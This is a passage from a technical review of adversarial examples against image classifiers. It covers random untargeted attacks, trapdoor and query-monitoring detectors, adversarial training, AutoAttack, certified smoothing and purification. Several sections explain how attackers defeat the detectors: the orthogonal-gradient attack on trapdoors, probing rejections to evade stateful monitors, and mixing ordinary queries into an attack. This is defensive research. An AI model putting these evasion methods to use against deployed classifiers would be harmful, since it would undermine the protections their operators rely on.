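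To a person, the new training set looks randomly labelled. The new network still classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, it reached 87.9 per cent. Because the draw included the correct class, the label was unrelated to what the picture showed, so nearly all of the information must have come from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues mention later work by Gabriel Goh, which found that a little could still have leaked through features that people can see.

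They also ran a version in which the original class determined the new one. This is the strongest possible class pattern, because the wrong label identifies the original class exactly. The network still learned, though less well, and classified 43.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Class features therefore appear in perturbations whether the attacker chooses the class at random or by a fixed rule. Class features are also the only kind of pattern for which random choice has been tested directly.

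Some adversarial examples contain very little of the wrong class. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-class experiment and got 62.0 per cent accuracy. They then made examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way from different random starting points. A network trained on these examples reached 11.3 per cent, barely better than guessing. Such examples exploit quirks of one network, and Crawford and colleagues call them bugs.

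To see how common bugs are, they compared the average output of four similar networks before and after an attack. They measured the change as a share of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 3/255 on CIFAR-10, 39.6 per cent of successful PGD examples changed the average output by less than a tenth of that difference. At 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did, so larger perturbations nearly always contain real features of the wrong class.

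Kwon and colleagues' perturbations probably contain fewer of these features. Crawford and colleagues needed an average $L_2$ perturbation of 0.38 to insert features that carry over to a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Kwon and colleagues' random untargeted attack averaged 0.17, again assuming the 0–255 scale. This comparison is only a rough guide because the networks and attacks differ.

The features are of limited use to a defender because they point only to $r$, the class that the classifier has already named, and give no information about the original class. Knowing whether an example contains them is more useful, because their presence affects how the classifier labels the example after small changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues aimed attacks at randomly drawn classes with a budget of 16/255, then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the results slightly. Ordinary PGD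 examples kept the wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time. The bugs, which lack these features, kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent of them went back to their original class.

A defender might recover the original class of a random untargeted example by making a few small changes to the image, if the attacker's perturbation is small enough to be mostly a bug. Nobody in these studies tried this on Carlini–Wagner examples with random targets. The attacker can respond with a larger perturbation, which adds more features of the wrong class and makes the wrong label stable.

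### Whether people can see these features

People can sometimes tell which wrong class a machine will choose. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes research in which people picked the label they thought a computer would give an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images. Kwon and colleagues' volunteers had a similar task and did no better than chance on CIFAR-10. The images they saw had changed by less than one grey level on average, so the changes were almost invisible.

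Whether the noise has a recognisable pattern also depends on the network that the attacker uses. Crawford and colleagues altered images until their internal representation matched that of an image from another class. With a normally trained network, the altered images still looked like the originals, but with an adversarially trained one, they looked like the other class. A person who recognised those features would again learn only $r$. If the original object is still visible, the person doesn't need the perturbation to name it.

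### Identifying the attack and estimating the perturbation

Different kinds of attack leave different patterns in the noise, so a defender may be able to tell which kind produced an image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, sorted adversarial examples into three families by whether the attacker used the model's gradients, its scores or only its labels. A defender who knows the family also knows what information the attacker could get.

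They trained an ordinary image classifier to recognise the family from the adversarial image alone. On CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack representing the gradient family, it was right 97.4 per cent of the time for $L_\infty$ attacks and 83.4 per cent for $L_2$ attacks, compared with a third of the time for guessing. These tests left out unaltered images, and adding them made the $L_2$ task harder. The Korean paper *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification Model* (Ko and Moon, 2021) instead identifies the attack from the classifier's hidden layers, taking the predicted class into account, and reports slightly higher accuracy than earlier methods.

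The perturbations tend to concentrate on the object in the image, which may reflect what the classifier has learned. In a picture of a horse, 96.4 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation fell inside a box drawn around the animal. For an attack that used only labels, the figure was 79.5 per cent. A sample of 50 images showed the same tendency. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest two causes: the gradient is largest on the object, and the attack starts from the original image, so it does not need to change the background. Neither cause depends on how the attacker picked the wrong class, but all their experiments used untargeted attacks.

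Identifying the attack family doesn't tell the defender whether the attacker drew the class at random. The ordinary and random versions of Carlini–Wagner use the same optimiser and should leave similar patterns in the noise. Knowing the family could help a defender choose the right confusion table, but that table is flat when the attacker draws the class at random.

Wang, Li and colleagues also summarise earlier attempts to learn more from an example. One infers the class that the attacker was aiming for, which adds little here, because after a successful random untargeted attack the classifier's output is that class. Another estimates the perturbation itself, and this could give back the original class. With an estimate $\hat\delta$, the defender classifies

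$$x' - \hat\delta = x + (\delta - \hat\delta)$$

The estimate of the noise doesn't have to be exact, because a classifier tolerates random errors much larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation. The error left after subtracting the estimate does no harm unless it happens to point towards a decision boundary. But estimating the noise is harder than detecting it, because it takes 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image instead of a yes or no, and each value typically changes by less than one grey level.

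## Can a defender plant a pattern in the model, or find one across many queries?

The methods so far rely on whatever clues a finished adversarial example happens to carry. A defender can get better clues by training the classifier so that attacks leave a known mark, or by monitoring the queries an attacker sends while building the example. Neither method depends on which wrong class the attacker randomly picks. But attackers who planned for the mark have avoided it, and query monitoring can't catch an attacker who builds the example entirely on another model.

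### Training shortcuts into the classifier

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) plant weaknesses called trapdoors in a classifier. A trapdoor is a faint pattern that the classifier learns to associate with one class, so adding it to almost any image makes the classifier predict that class. An attacker's optimiser searches for an easy way to reach a class, and the trapdoor should be easier to find than any natural weakness. Attackers use the same technique to hide backdoors in a model's training data.

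For each class $t$, the defender makes a pattern $\Delta_t$. In the main experiments this was five small squares of random values at random positions, blended into the image at 10 per cent strength. The defender then trains the network's parameters $\theta$ on images with and without the patterns:

$$\min_\theta \; J(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{t \neq y} J(x+\Delta_t,\, t)$$

The first term rewards the correct answer on an ordinary image. The second rewards the answer $t$ when the image contains the trapdoor for $t$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

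After training, the defender records a signature for each trapdoor. If $g(x)$ is the list of neuron activations just before the network's final layer, the signature is the average over many images containing the trapdoor:

$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta_t)\big]$$

When the classifier labels a new image $x'$ as $t$, the detector flags it if

$$\cos\big(g(x'), S_t\big) > \phi_t$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The defender uses ordinary images to set the threshold $\phi_t$, based on how many false alarms are acceptable.

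Shan and colleagues protected every class in four classifiers, which recognised digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, 43 kinds of traffic sign and the faces of 1,283 people. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector caught at least 94 per cent of the examples from each of six attacks. For Carlini–Wagner, the rates ranged from 94.0 to 98.7 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1 per cent, and training time increased by at most 50 per cent.

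Raising the attack's confidence margin easily defeats the score-gap detector, but here detection stayed between 97 and 100 per cent as the margin rose from 0 to 100. Shan and colleagues suggest that aiming for high confidence makes an attack less likely to exploit a small natural weakness and more likely to exploit the strong planted one.

They also prove that an example whose activations closely resemble those of a trapdoored image will very probably be assigned to the trapdoor's class. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every attack has to follow the trapdoor.

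### Why every class needs a trapdoor

Against an ordinary untargeted attack, a few trapdoors might be enough, because they could make their classes the easiest to reach. In a random untargeted attack, the attacker picks the target class at random before the search begins, so protecting $m$ of $K$ equally common classes covers only a fraction $m/K$ of attacks. A single trapdoor would cover a tenth of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and fewer than one in a thousand on the face classifier.

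A defender can protect every class with little downside. The face network learned all 1,283 trapdoors, and each one made the network predict its class at least 97 per cent of the time. Shan and colleagues aimed attacks at every class in the fully protected models, so their detection rates should also apply to an attacker who picks target classes at random and doesn't know about the trapdoors.

However, a trapdoor doesn't reveal the original class. Its signature is an average over images of many classes, so a match shows only that someone pushed the image towards $t$. A defender could try planting a separate pattern for each pair of original and wrong classes to identify both. That would take 90 patterns for CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 million for the face classifier, and Shan and colleagues didn't try it.

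### How attackers avoid the trapdoors

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the basic version of the defence using code its designers had shared with him. His first attack raised the classifier's loss while lowering the similarity to the signature, with a fixed weighting of the two aims. This cut the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

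A fixed weight wastes part of the budget, because the attack may keep lowering the similarity of an image that the classifier still labels correctly. Carlini therefore alternated. While the image is misclassified, the attack lowers the similarity. While the classifier is still right, the attack raises the loss, but only in directions that leave the similarity alone. If $a$ is the gradient of the loss and $b$ the gradient of the similarity, the direction of that step is

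$$v = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\, b$$

For instance, if $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (0, 2)$, then $v = (3, 0)$. The step still raises the loss, but it no longer moves along the direction that would trigger the detector.

This reduced the AUC to 0.02 at the usual budget of 8/255. With a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of ordinary images, the detector caught no adversarial examples. The whole attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code.

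An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it well by averaging the activations of ordinary adversarial examples, because these fall into the trapdoor. An attacker who picks target classes at random would need an estimate for each class, which is little extra work when there are ten.

In the final version of their paper, Shan and colleagues accept that Carlini's attacks break the basic defence and offer two changes. The detector compares only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can redraw at any time, and the defender plants several trapdoors per class. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90 per cent of the time against the basic version, and about 40 per cent when the detector used a random 5 per cent of the neurons. With both changes, an attacker who had to estimate the signatures succeeded slightly less than 40 per cent of the time. Each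 figure comes from only 50 attacks, and Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Carlini did not test the amended defence, but a group that included him did so a year later. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) develops the alternating attack further and tests it on a CIFAR-10 version of the defence with neuron sampling. The group drew each target uniformly from the wrong classes, which made this a random untargeted attack. When the detector flagged 5 per cent of ordinary images, every attack reached its target class undetected. Even when it flagged half of all ordinary images, 92 to 93 per cent of attacks succeeded, according to the paper's table. Shan's team confirmed that the examples evaded the detector.

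The same method also defeated Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector, which looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. So far, trapdoors and pixel statistics have worked only against attackers who don't know about them.

*Training with Honeypots* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It trains a model so that a successful attack tends to produce a honeypot, an answer that resembles a harmful one but has little practical use. It is hard to choose how realistic to make the honeypots. Obvious nonsense may be too far from a real harmful answer to change how the model fails, while a convincing honeypot may give the attacker something useful.

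### Watching for similar queries

An attacker who can't see inside the model has to learn by trial and error. This usually means sending hundreds or thousands of slight variations on one picture, which ordinary users rarely do.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, describes a defence that keeps a history of each user's queries. For every new query, it measures the average distance to the $k$ most similar earlier ones and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. The threshold is low enough that submitting the whole training set in random order would trigger an alarm for only 0.1 per cent of the images.

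Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with those of all users, which also catches an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts. To make this fast, they reduce each image to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 image, the procedure is:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 grey levels, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the 3,072 values in a row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
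3. Apply a one-way hash to each segment, which turns it into an unpredictable number. The hash includes a secret value, so the attacker can't work out the result in advance.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 segments. If 30 scattered changes survive the rounding, they alter about 600 segments, or a fifth of the total, so the old and new fingerprints should still share about 40 of their 50 numbers, well above the threshold.

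The next table compares the two detectors on CIFAR-10. Li, Shan and colleagues drew a random wrong class for every attack, so these results apply directly to a random untargeted attack. NES estimates the gradient from random variations of the image, while ECO uses the scores to search without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Median queries to succeed, undefended | First alarm, stateful detection | First alarm, Blacklight | Queries flagged, stateful detection | Queries flagged, Blacklight |
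|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 1,961 | 52 | 2 | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| NES, using labels | 6,447 | 52 | 2 | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Boundary attack | 2,076 | 54 | 28 | 1.0% | 68.8% |
| ECO | 760 | 53 | 2 | 1.8% | 99.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 957 | 52 | 6 | 1.7% | 96.4% |

Both detectors detected every attack long before it would normally have succeeded. Stateful detection clears its history after an alarm and relies on banning the account, so attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time. Blacklight instead rejects each flagged query, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight falsely flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary test images.

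Blacklight clears its records periodically, for example once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset, but with daily resets the fastest attack would take about three years.

A query log might also recover the original class. The score-based version of NES starts from the original image, so the classifier should label the earliest queries with the original class, whichever wrong class the attacker has drawn. A defender who stored a label beside each fingerprint could look it up. The label-only version of NES, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump start from an image of the drawn class instead, so their earliest queries don't reveal the original class. But many of HopSkipJump's later queries land just across the boundary, where the label is often the original class. These are inferences from how the attacks work, since Li, Shan and colleagues measured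 only detection.

### Watching how the queries change

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at the changes between queries instead of the images themselves. If $\delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}$ is the change from one query to the next, they compute the cosine between successive changes:

$$\mathrm{DS}_i = \cos(\delta_{i-1}, \delta_i)$$

To estimate a gradient, HopSkipJump sends the current image with different random noise each time, such as $x+u_1$, $x+u_2$ and $x+u_3$. The changes from one query to the next are $u_2-u_1$ and $u_3-u_2$. With thousands of pixels, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular and have nearly the same length $\ell$. The dot product of the two changes is therefore about $-\ell^2$, and each change has length about $\sqrt{2}\,\ell$, so the cosine between them is about $-0.5$. NES sends its noise in opposite pairs, $x+u_1$ and then $x-u_1$,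 which gives a cosine of about $-0.71$.

Unrelated photographs also average about $-0.5$, for much the same reason, but their values are widely spread. The detector therefore passes a histogram of the last 256 values to a small neural network trained to recognise the shapes that attacks produce. These shapes should be the same when the attacker picks a target class at random, because the noise is random whichever class the attacker wants, but the tests used ordinary untargeted attacks.

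The detector caught at least 99.4 per cent of the queries from each of six attacks. Its biggest advantage was against the boundary attack on CIFAR-10, where it caught 99.98 per cent of queries, compared with 24 per cent for Blacklight. The next table shows the share of ordinary images that each detector falsely flagged.

| Stream of ordinary images | Blacklight | Changes between queries |
|---|---|---|
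| ImageNet photographs, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes filmed from a car | 2.17% | 0% |
| Night-time infrared images from the air | 16.92% | 1.29% |
| Very similar film frames | 25.47% | 17.99% |

Both detectors have trouble with film frames, because successive frames are nearly identical even when nobody is attacking. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns of the same problem with stills from security cameras. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* treats the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms as fundamental to detectors that look for similar queries.

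### How attackers get past the monitors

An attacker can learn from a rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack first tries variations of different sizes to find how far apart queries need to be. It then generates queries at roughly that distance, discards any that the defence rejects and continues the search with the rest. Against the best of four defences, including Blacklight, the success rate rose from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

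A defender could hide this information by returning misleading answers instead of rejecting queries. Li, Shan and colleagues considered this for Blacklight but preferred rejection, partly because producing convincing false answers takes more computation.

In tests by Park and colleagues, four versions of Feng's attack succeeded 75 to 98 per cent of the time against Blacklight. Against the detector that tracks changes between queries, three versions never succeeded and one succeeded 5 per cent of the time. But Feng and colleagues had designed the attack to evade similarity checks, so this is a weak test of a detector that works differently.

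Mixing ordinary images into the queries evades detection more effectively. Park and colleagues' detector still caught everything with up to 1.5 ordinary images per attack query, but detection fell to about 80 per cent with two and nearly zero with ten. The only drawback for the attacker is having to send more queries. At 2.5 ordinary images per attack query, one attack that uses only labels needed 7,095 queries instead of 2,221.

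Park and colleagues responded by adding a filter that reduces each query to a small map of its edges and ignores images unlike the recent ones. With ten ordinary images per attack query, the filter brought detection back above 99 per cent. But Feng's attack evades similarity checks, and the filter is one, so an attacker might be able to space the queries far enough apart for the filter to ignore them too. Park and colleagues don't report testing that combination.

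Newer defences use more of the query history. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links similar queries in a graph to catch long-running attacks mixed in with ordinary traffic. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* adds the sequence of scores that the classifier returned. It also describes a detector that flags accounts with many near-ties between the top two classes, applying the score-gap clue to a whole series of queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) targets attackers who use the scores and adapt to the defence.

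### Attacks prepared on another model

Kwon and colleagues' random untargeted attack assumes white-box access, so the attacker can build the adversarial example on a private copy of the model and submit only the finished image. A query monitor then receives a single image and has nothing to compare it to. Li, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight can't stop examples made on a substitute model. When they combined it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the substitute attack they tried never succeeded.

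Monitoring can still make concealment harder for an attacker who doesn't have the real model. If it forces the attacker to craft the attack on a substitute model, the real model often won't predict the randomly drawn class, and part of the class pattern returns.

When Shan and colleagues trained a substitute model by querying a traffic-sign classifier with one protected class, the substitute learned the trapdoor too. The detector caught more than 95 per cent of the adversarial examples made on the substitute, with 5 per cent false alarms. Examples made on a version of the network without trapdoors reached their intended class at most 3 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't count examples that were assigned to another wrong class, which would still be errors.

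The defender has to plant the trapdoors before the attack, so defending a classifier already in use means retraining and replacing it. If an attacker learns the signatures, the defender can train a new set, but Carlini's method of estimating signatures would work on the new set too.

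## Does making the classifier robust to every wrong class remove the problem?

Yes, it removes the problem for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. No random untargeted attack within the budget can succeed on such an image, whichever class the attacker draws, so the defender doesn't need a confusion table, detector or query log. But the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers still fail on about a quarter of test images at the usual budget, and attackers can exceed that budget.

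### One argument for all the wrong classes

Take an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and a budget $\varepsilon$. Let $U$ be the set of perturbations within the budget that cause any error, and $T_r$ the set of those that make the classifier answer $r$:

$$U = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon,\; C(x+\delta) \neq y\}, \qquad T_r = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon,\; C(x+\delta) = r\}$$

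Then

$$U = \bigcup_{r \neq y} T_r$$

The classifier always outputs exactly one class. Every perturbation in $U$ makes that output some wrong class $r$ instead of $y$, so the perturbation is also in $T_r$. Conversely, every perturbation in any $T_r$ causes an error, so it is in $U$. Therefore $U$ is empty exactly when every $T_r$ is empty.

The argument holds however the attacker found $\delta$, as long as $\delta$ stays within the budget. It therefore covers the tricks that defeated the detectors, such as a larger confidence margin, copied scores or a smooth perturbation. Kwon and colleagues' attack has no budget, so it could probably still reach the drawn class on a robust classifier, but only with a larger perturbation.

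A classifier can resist most random untargeted attacks without being robust. Suppose an attacker can move each CIFAR-10 image into exactly one wrong class. An attacker who picks one wrong class at random as the target fails eight times out of nine, while an ordinary untargeted attack always succeeds. The classifier would score 89 per cent in a test with random targets, although its robust accuracy is zero. With ImageNet's thousand classes, it would score 99.9 per cent in the same test.

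More generally, let $A$ be the robust accuracy, $K$ the number of classes and $P$ the share of images on which a single random draw succeeds. Then

$$\frac{1-A}{K-1} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1-A$$

The lower limit applies when each vulnerable image has only one wrong class within reach, and the upper limit applies when every wrong class is within reach. An attacker who draws another class after each failure always reaches the upper limit.

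### Training on attacked images

To make a classifier robust, the defender has to reduce its errors under the worst perturbation for each image. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, call the average of these worst-case errors the adversarial risk. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. An error count has no useful gradient, so adversarial training replaces it with the loss $J$:

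$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker's problem is inside the brackets, and the defender chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the attacker's best result as poor as possible. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD as an approximation. With the settings in Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it works like this:

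1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255, from a random start within the budget of 8/255.
3. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack it from scratch, because the network has changed.

The attack in step 2 is untargeted, so the training doesn't have to go through the wrong classes one by one.

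Many recent classifiers use a variant called TRADES, which separates ordinary accuracy from stability:

$$J(x,y) + \beta\, D\big(F(x), F(x')\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the class probabilities differ between the original image and the attacked one, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference matters. A larger $\beta$ is supposed to increase robustness but reduce accuracy on unaltered images. However, Wu, Song and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy peaked at $\beta = 3$. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.35 to 93.07 per cent and robust accuracy from 71.31 to 70.69 per cent.

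Running the attack inside the training loop makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training, by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate. "Fast" methods need less computation, usually because they take only one attack step. They sometimes suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that fails this way in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 failed, and a small network reached 50.45 per cent robust accuracy. On a second set of attacks, it came within 0.1 points of training with many attack steps.

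### How AutoAttack looks for errors

A low training loss doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, since PGD may have missed the worst perturbation. The standard check is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss
- the same method aimed at one wrong class at a time
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation and also aims at one class at a time
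- Square Attack, which uses only the scores.

AutoAttack's two targeted attacks try the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Each CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong classes, so AutoAttack searches every $T_r$ separately. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it.

The targeted PGD attack uses a loss that a defender can't disable by rescaling the scores. If $Z_{(1)}, Z_{(2)}, \dots$ are the logits in descending order, the attack for target $t$ raises

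$$-\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Z_{(3)} + Z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over the target. If a defender multiplies all the logits by 100, the softmax probabilities become almost exactly 0 and 1, and the usual loss leaves hardly any gradient to follow. This ratio stays the same because the numerator and the denominator both grow by a factor of 100.

On ImageNet, AutoAttack's nine targets are fewer than 1 per cent of the wrong classes. This matters little for measuring robust accuracy, because one error per image is enough and the highest-scoring wrong classes are usually the easiest to reach. But AutoAttack can't be used to measure how often an attack could reach a randomly drawn ImageNet class.

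Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may find errors that it missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore also lists the lowest accuracy under any known attack. The MeanSparse classifier scored 75.28 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would put it first. It contains a step that interferes with gradients, and when attackers replaced that step with a smooth approximation, its accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent. Another entry's accuracy fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent.

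### How robust the best classifiers are

The top entry on that leaderboard is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained it on real images and 300 million synthetic ones, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97 per cent in 2025, with a Transformer trained for 10,000 epochs on a cluster of Google's AI chips. At their reported speed, that would take about 43 hours if an epoch is 50,000 images. Their network isn't on the leaderboard, so it may not have been tested against the same extra attacks as MeanSparse.

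Synthetic images account for much of the recent progress. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller Transformer only on CIFAR-10's training images, it resisted 40-step PGD on 56.85 per cent of test images. Replacing 90 per cent of the training data with synthetic images raised this to 73.77 per cent.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0 per cent with a billion-parameter network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They trained it first on billions of shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger images with stronger ones. This took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

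| Classifier | Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' original method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
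| Previous best, Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

More computation alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic data, the loss for a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images is

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta'}} + E$$

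where $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. On this basis, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That forecast assumes today's training methods and extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so it is better evidence of poor returns from scaling than of a fixed limit.

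### Guarantees from noisy votes

AutoAttack can show that a classifier fails, but not that it is safe. Randomised smoothing gives a proof for individual images, by having the classifier vote on many noisy copies:

1. Make a small number of copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and note the class that wins most often. Call it $A$.
2. Make a much larger set of fresh noisy copies, for example 10,000, and count the votes for $A$.
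3. From this count, calculate a value $p_A$ that the true probability of a vote for $A$ almost certainly exceeds.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, answer $A$. Otherwise, decline to answer.

If no other class gets votes with a probability above $p_B$, the winner can't change within an $L_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The defender usually sets $p_B$ to its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, rather than estimating it. This simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

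The formula comes from the worst-case arrangement of votes. Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. The votes for $A$ fall fastest if a flat boundary separates them from all the others and the image moves straight towards it. Even then, the probability of a vote for $A$ is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches $R$.

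For example, suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the defender is confident that at least 98 per cent of noisy copies of a picture get the label "dog". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.98)$ is about 2.05, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.05 \approx 0.51$. No perturbation with a smaller $L_2$ norm can change the winning class to cat, ship or anything else. Kwon and colleagues' random untargeted attack needed an average $L_2$ norm of 0.17 on an undefended network, if their figures are on the 0–255 scale.

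The same radius gives much less protection against an $L_\infty$ attacker. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.4/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of 0.51, so the certificate doesn't cover the usual budget of 8/255. Larger radii are hard to obtain. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident only that $p_A$ is above 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. More noise would increase the radius, but it would also make the pictures harder to classify.

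Pinot and colleagues analyse a simpler classifier, which answers from a single noisy copy without a vote. They prove that a perturbation of $L_2$ size $\alpha$ raises its error rate by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

If $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, this is 0.38, so a classifier that is right 83 per cent of the time would stay right at least 45 per cent of the time. Their CIFAR-10 results are similar, with over 82 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and a guaranteed 45 per cent at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. Their theory uses pixel values from −1 to 1. If the experiments did too, that budget is 0.25 on the scale used for the dog.

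For the usual $L_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists one model from 2020 with a formal proof of robustness. It is provably correct on 32.24 per cent of test images, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy only to 32.64 per cent, so the proof covers almost every image on which the model withstands that attack. But the model classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and the best classifiers without a proof have more than twice its robust accuracy. These certified results date from 2020 and 2021, so they are a lower bound on what certification can achieve now.

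### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. It usually relies on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. The defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, uses the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. This could recover the original class whichever wrong class the attacker picked at random, even if the defender doesn't know there was an attack.

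Purification is hard to test because it is random and involves many steps. In 2023 Lee and Kim proposed a more demanding test. According to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), the attacker takes 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and estimates the gradient at each step from 20 random runs of the defence, for a total of 4,000 gradient calculations per image.

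In a similar comparison, *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports that Lee and Kim's purification method gets 55.82 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 and 90.16 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. The paper's own defence, which purifies only the images a detector flags, gets 67.53 and 94.16 per cent. Both have well below the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained classifiers, though those classifiers use far larger training sets and are tested with AutoAttack, which is a different test.

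### The images that are still vulnerable

AutoAttack left Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier wrong on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. By the inequality above, a random untargeted attack that draws once would succeed on between 2.9 and 26.3 per cent of the images. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images is 93.68 per cent, so about 632 of the 2,629 were wrong before any attack. A defence that stopped every attack but corrected no other errors could therefore prevent misclassification on at most about 20 per cent of the test set.

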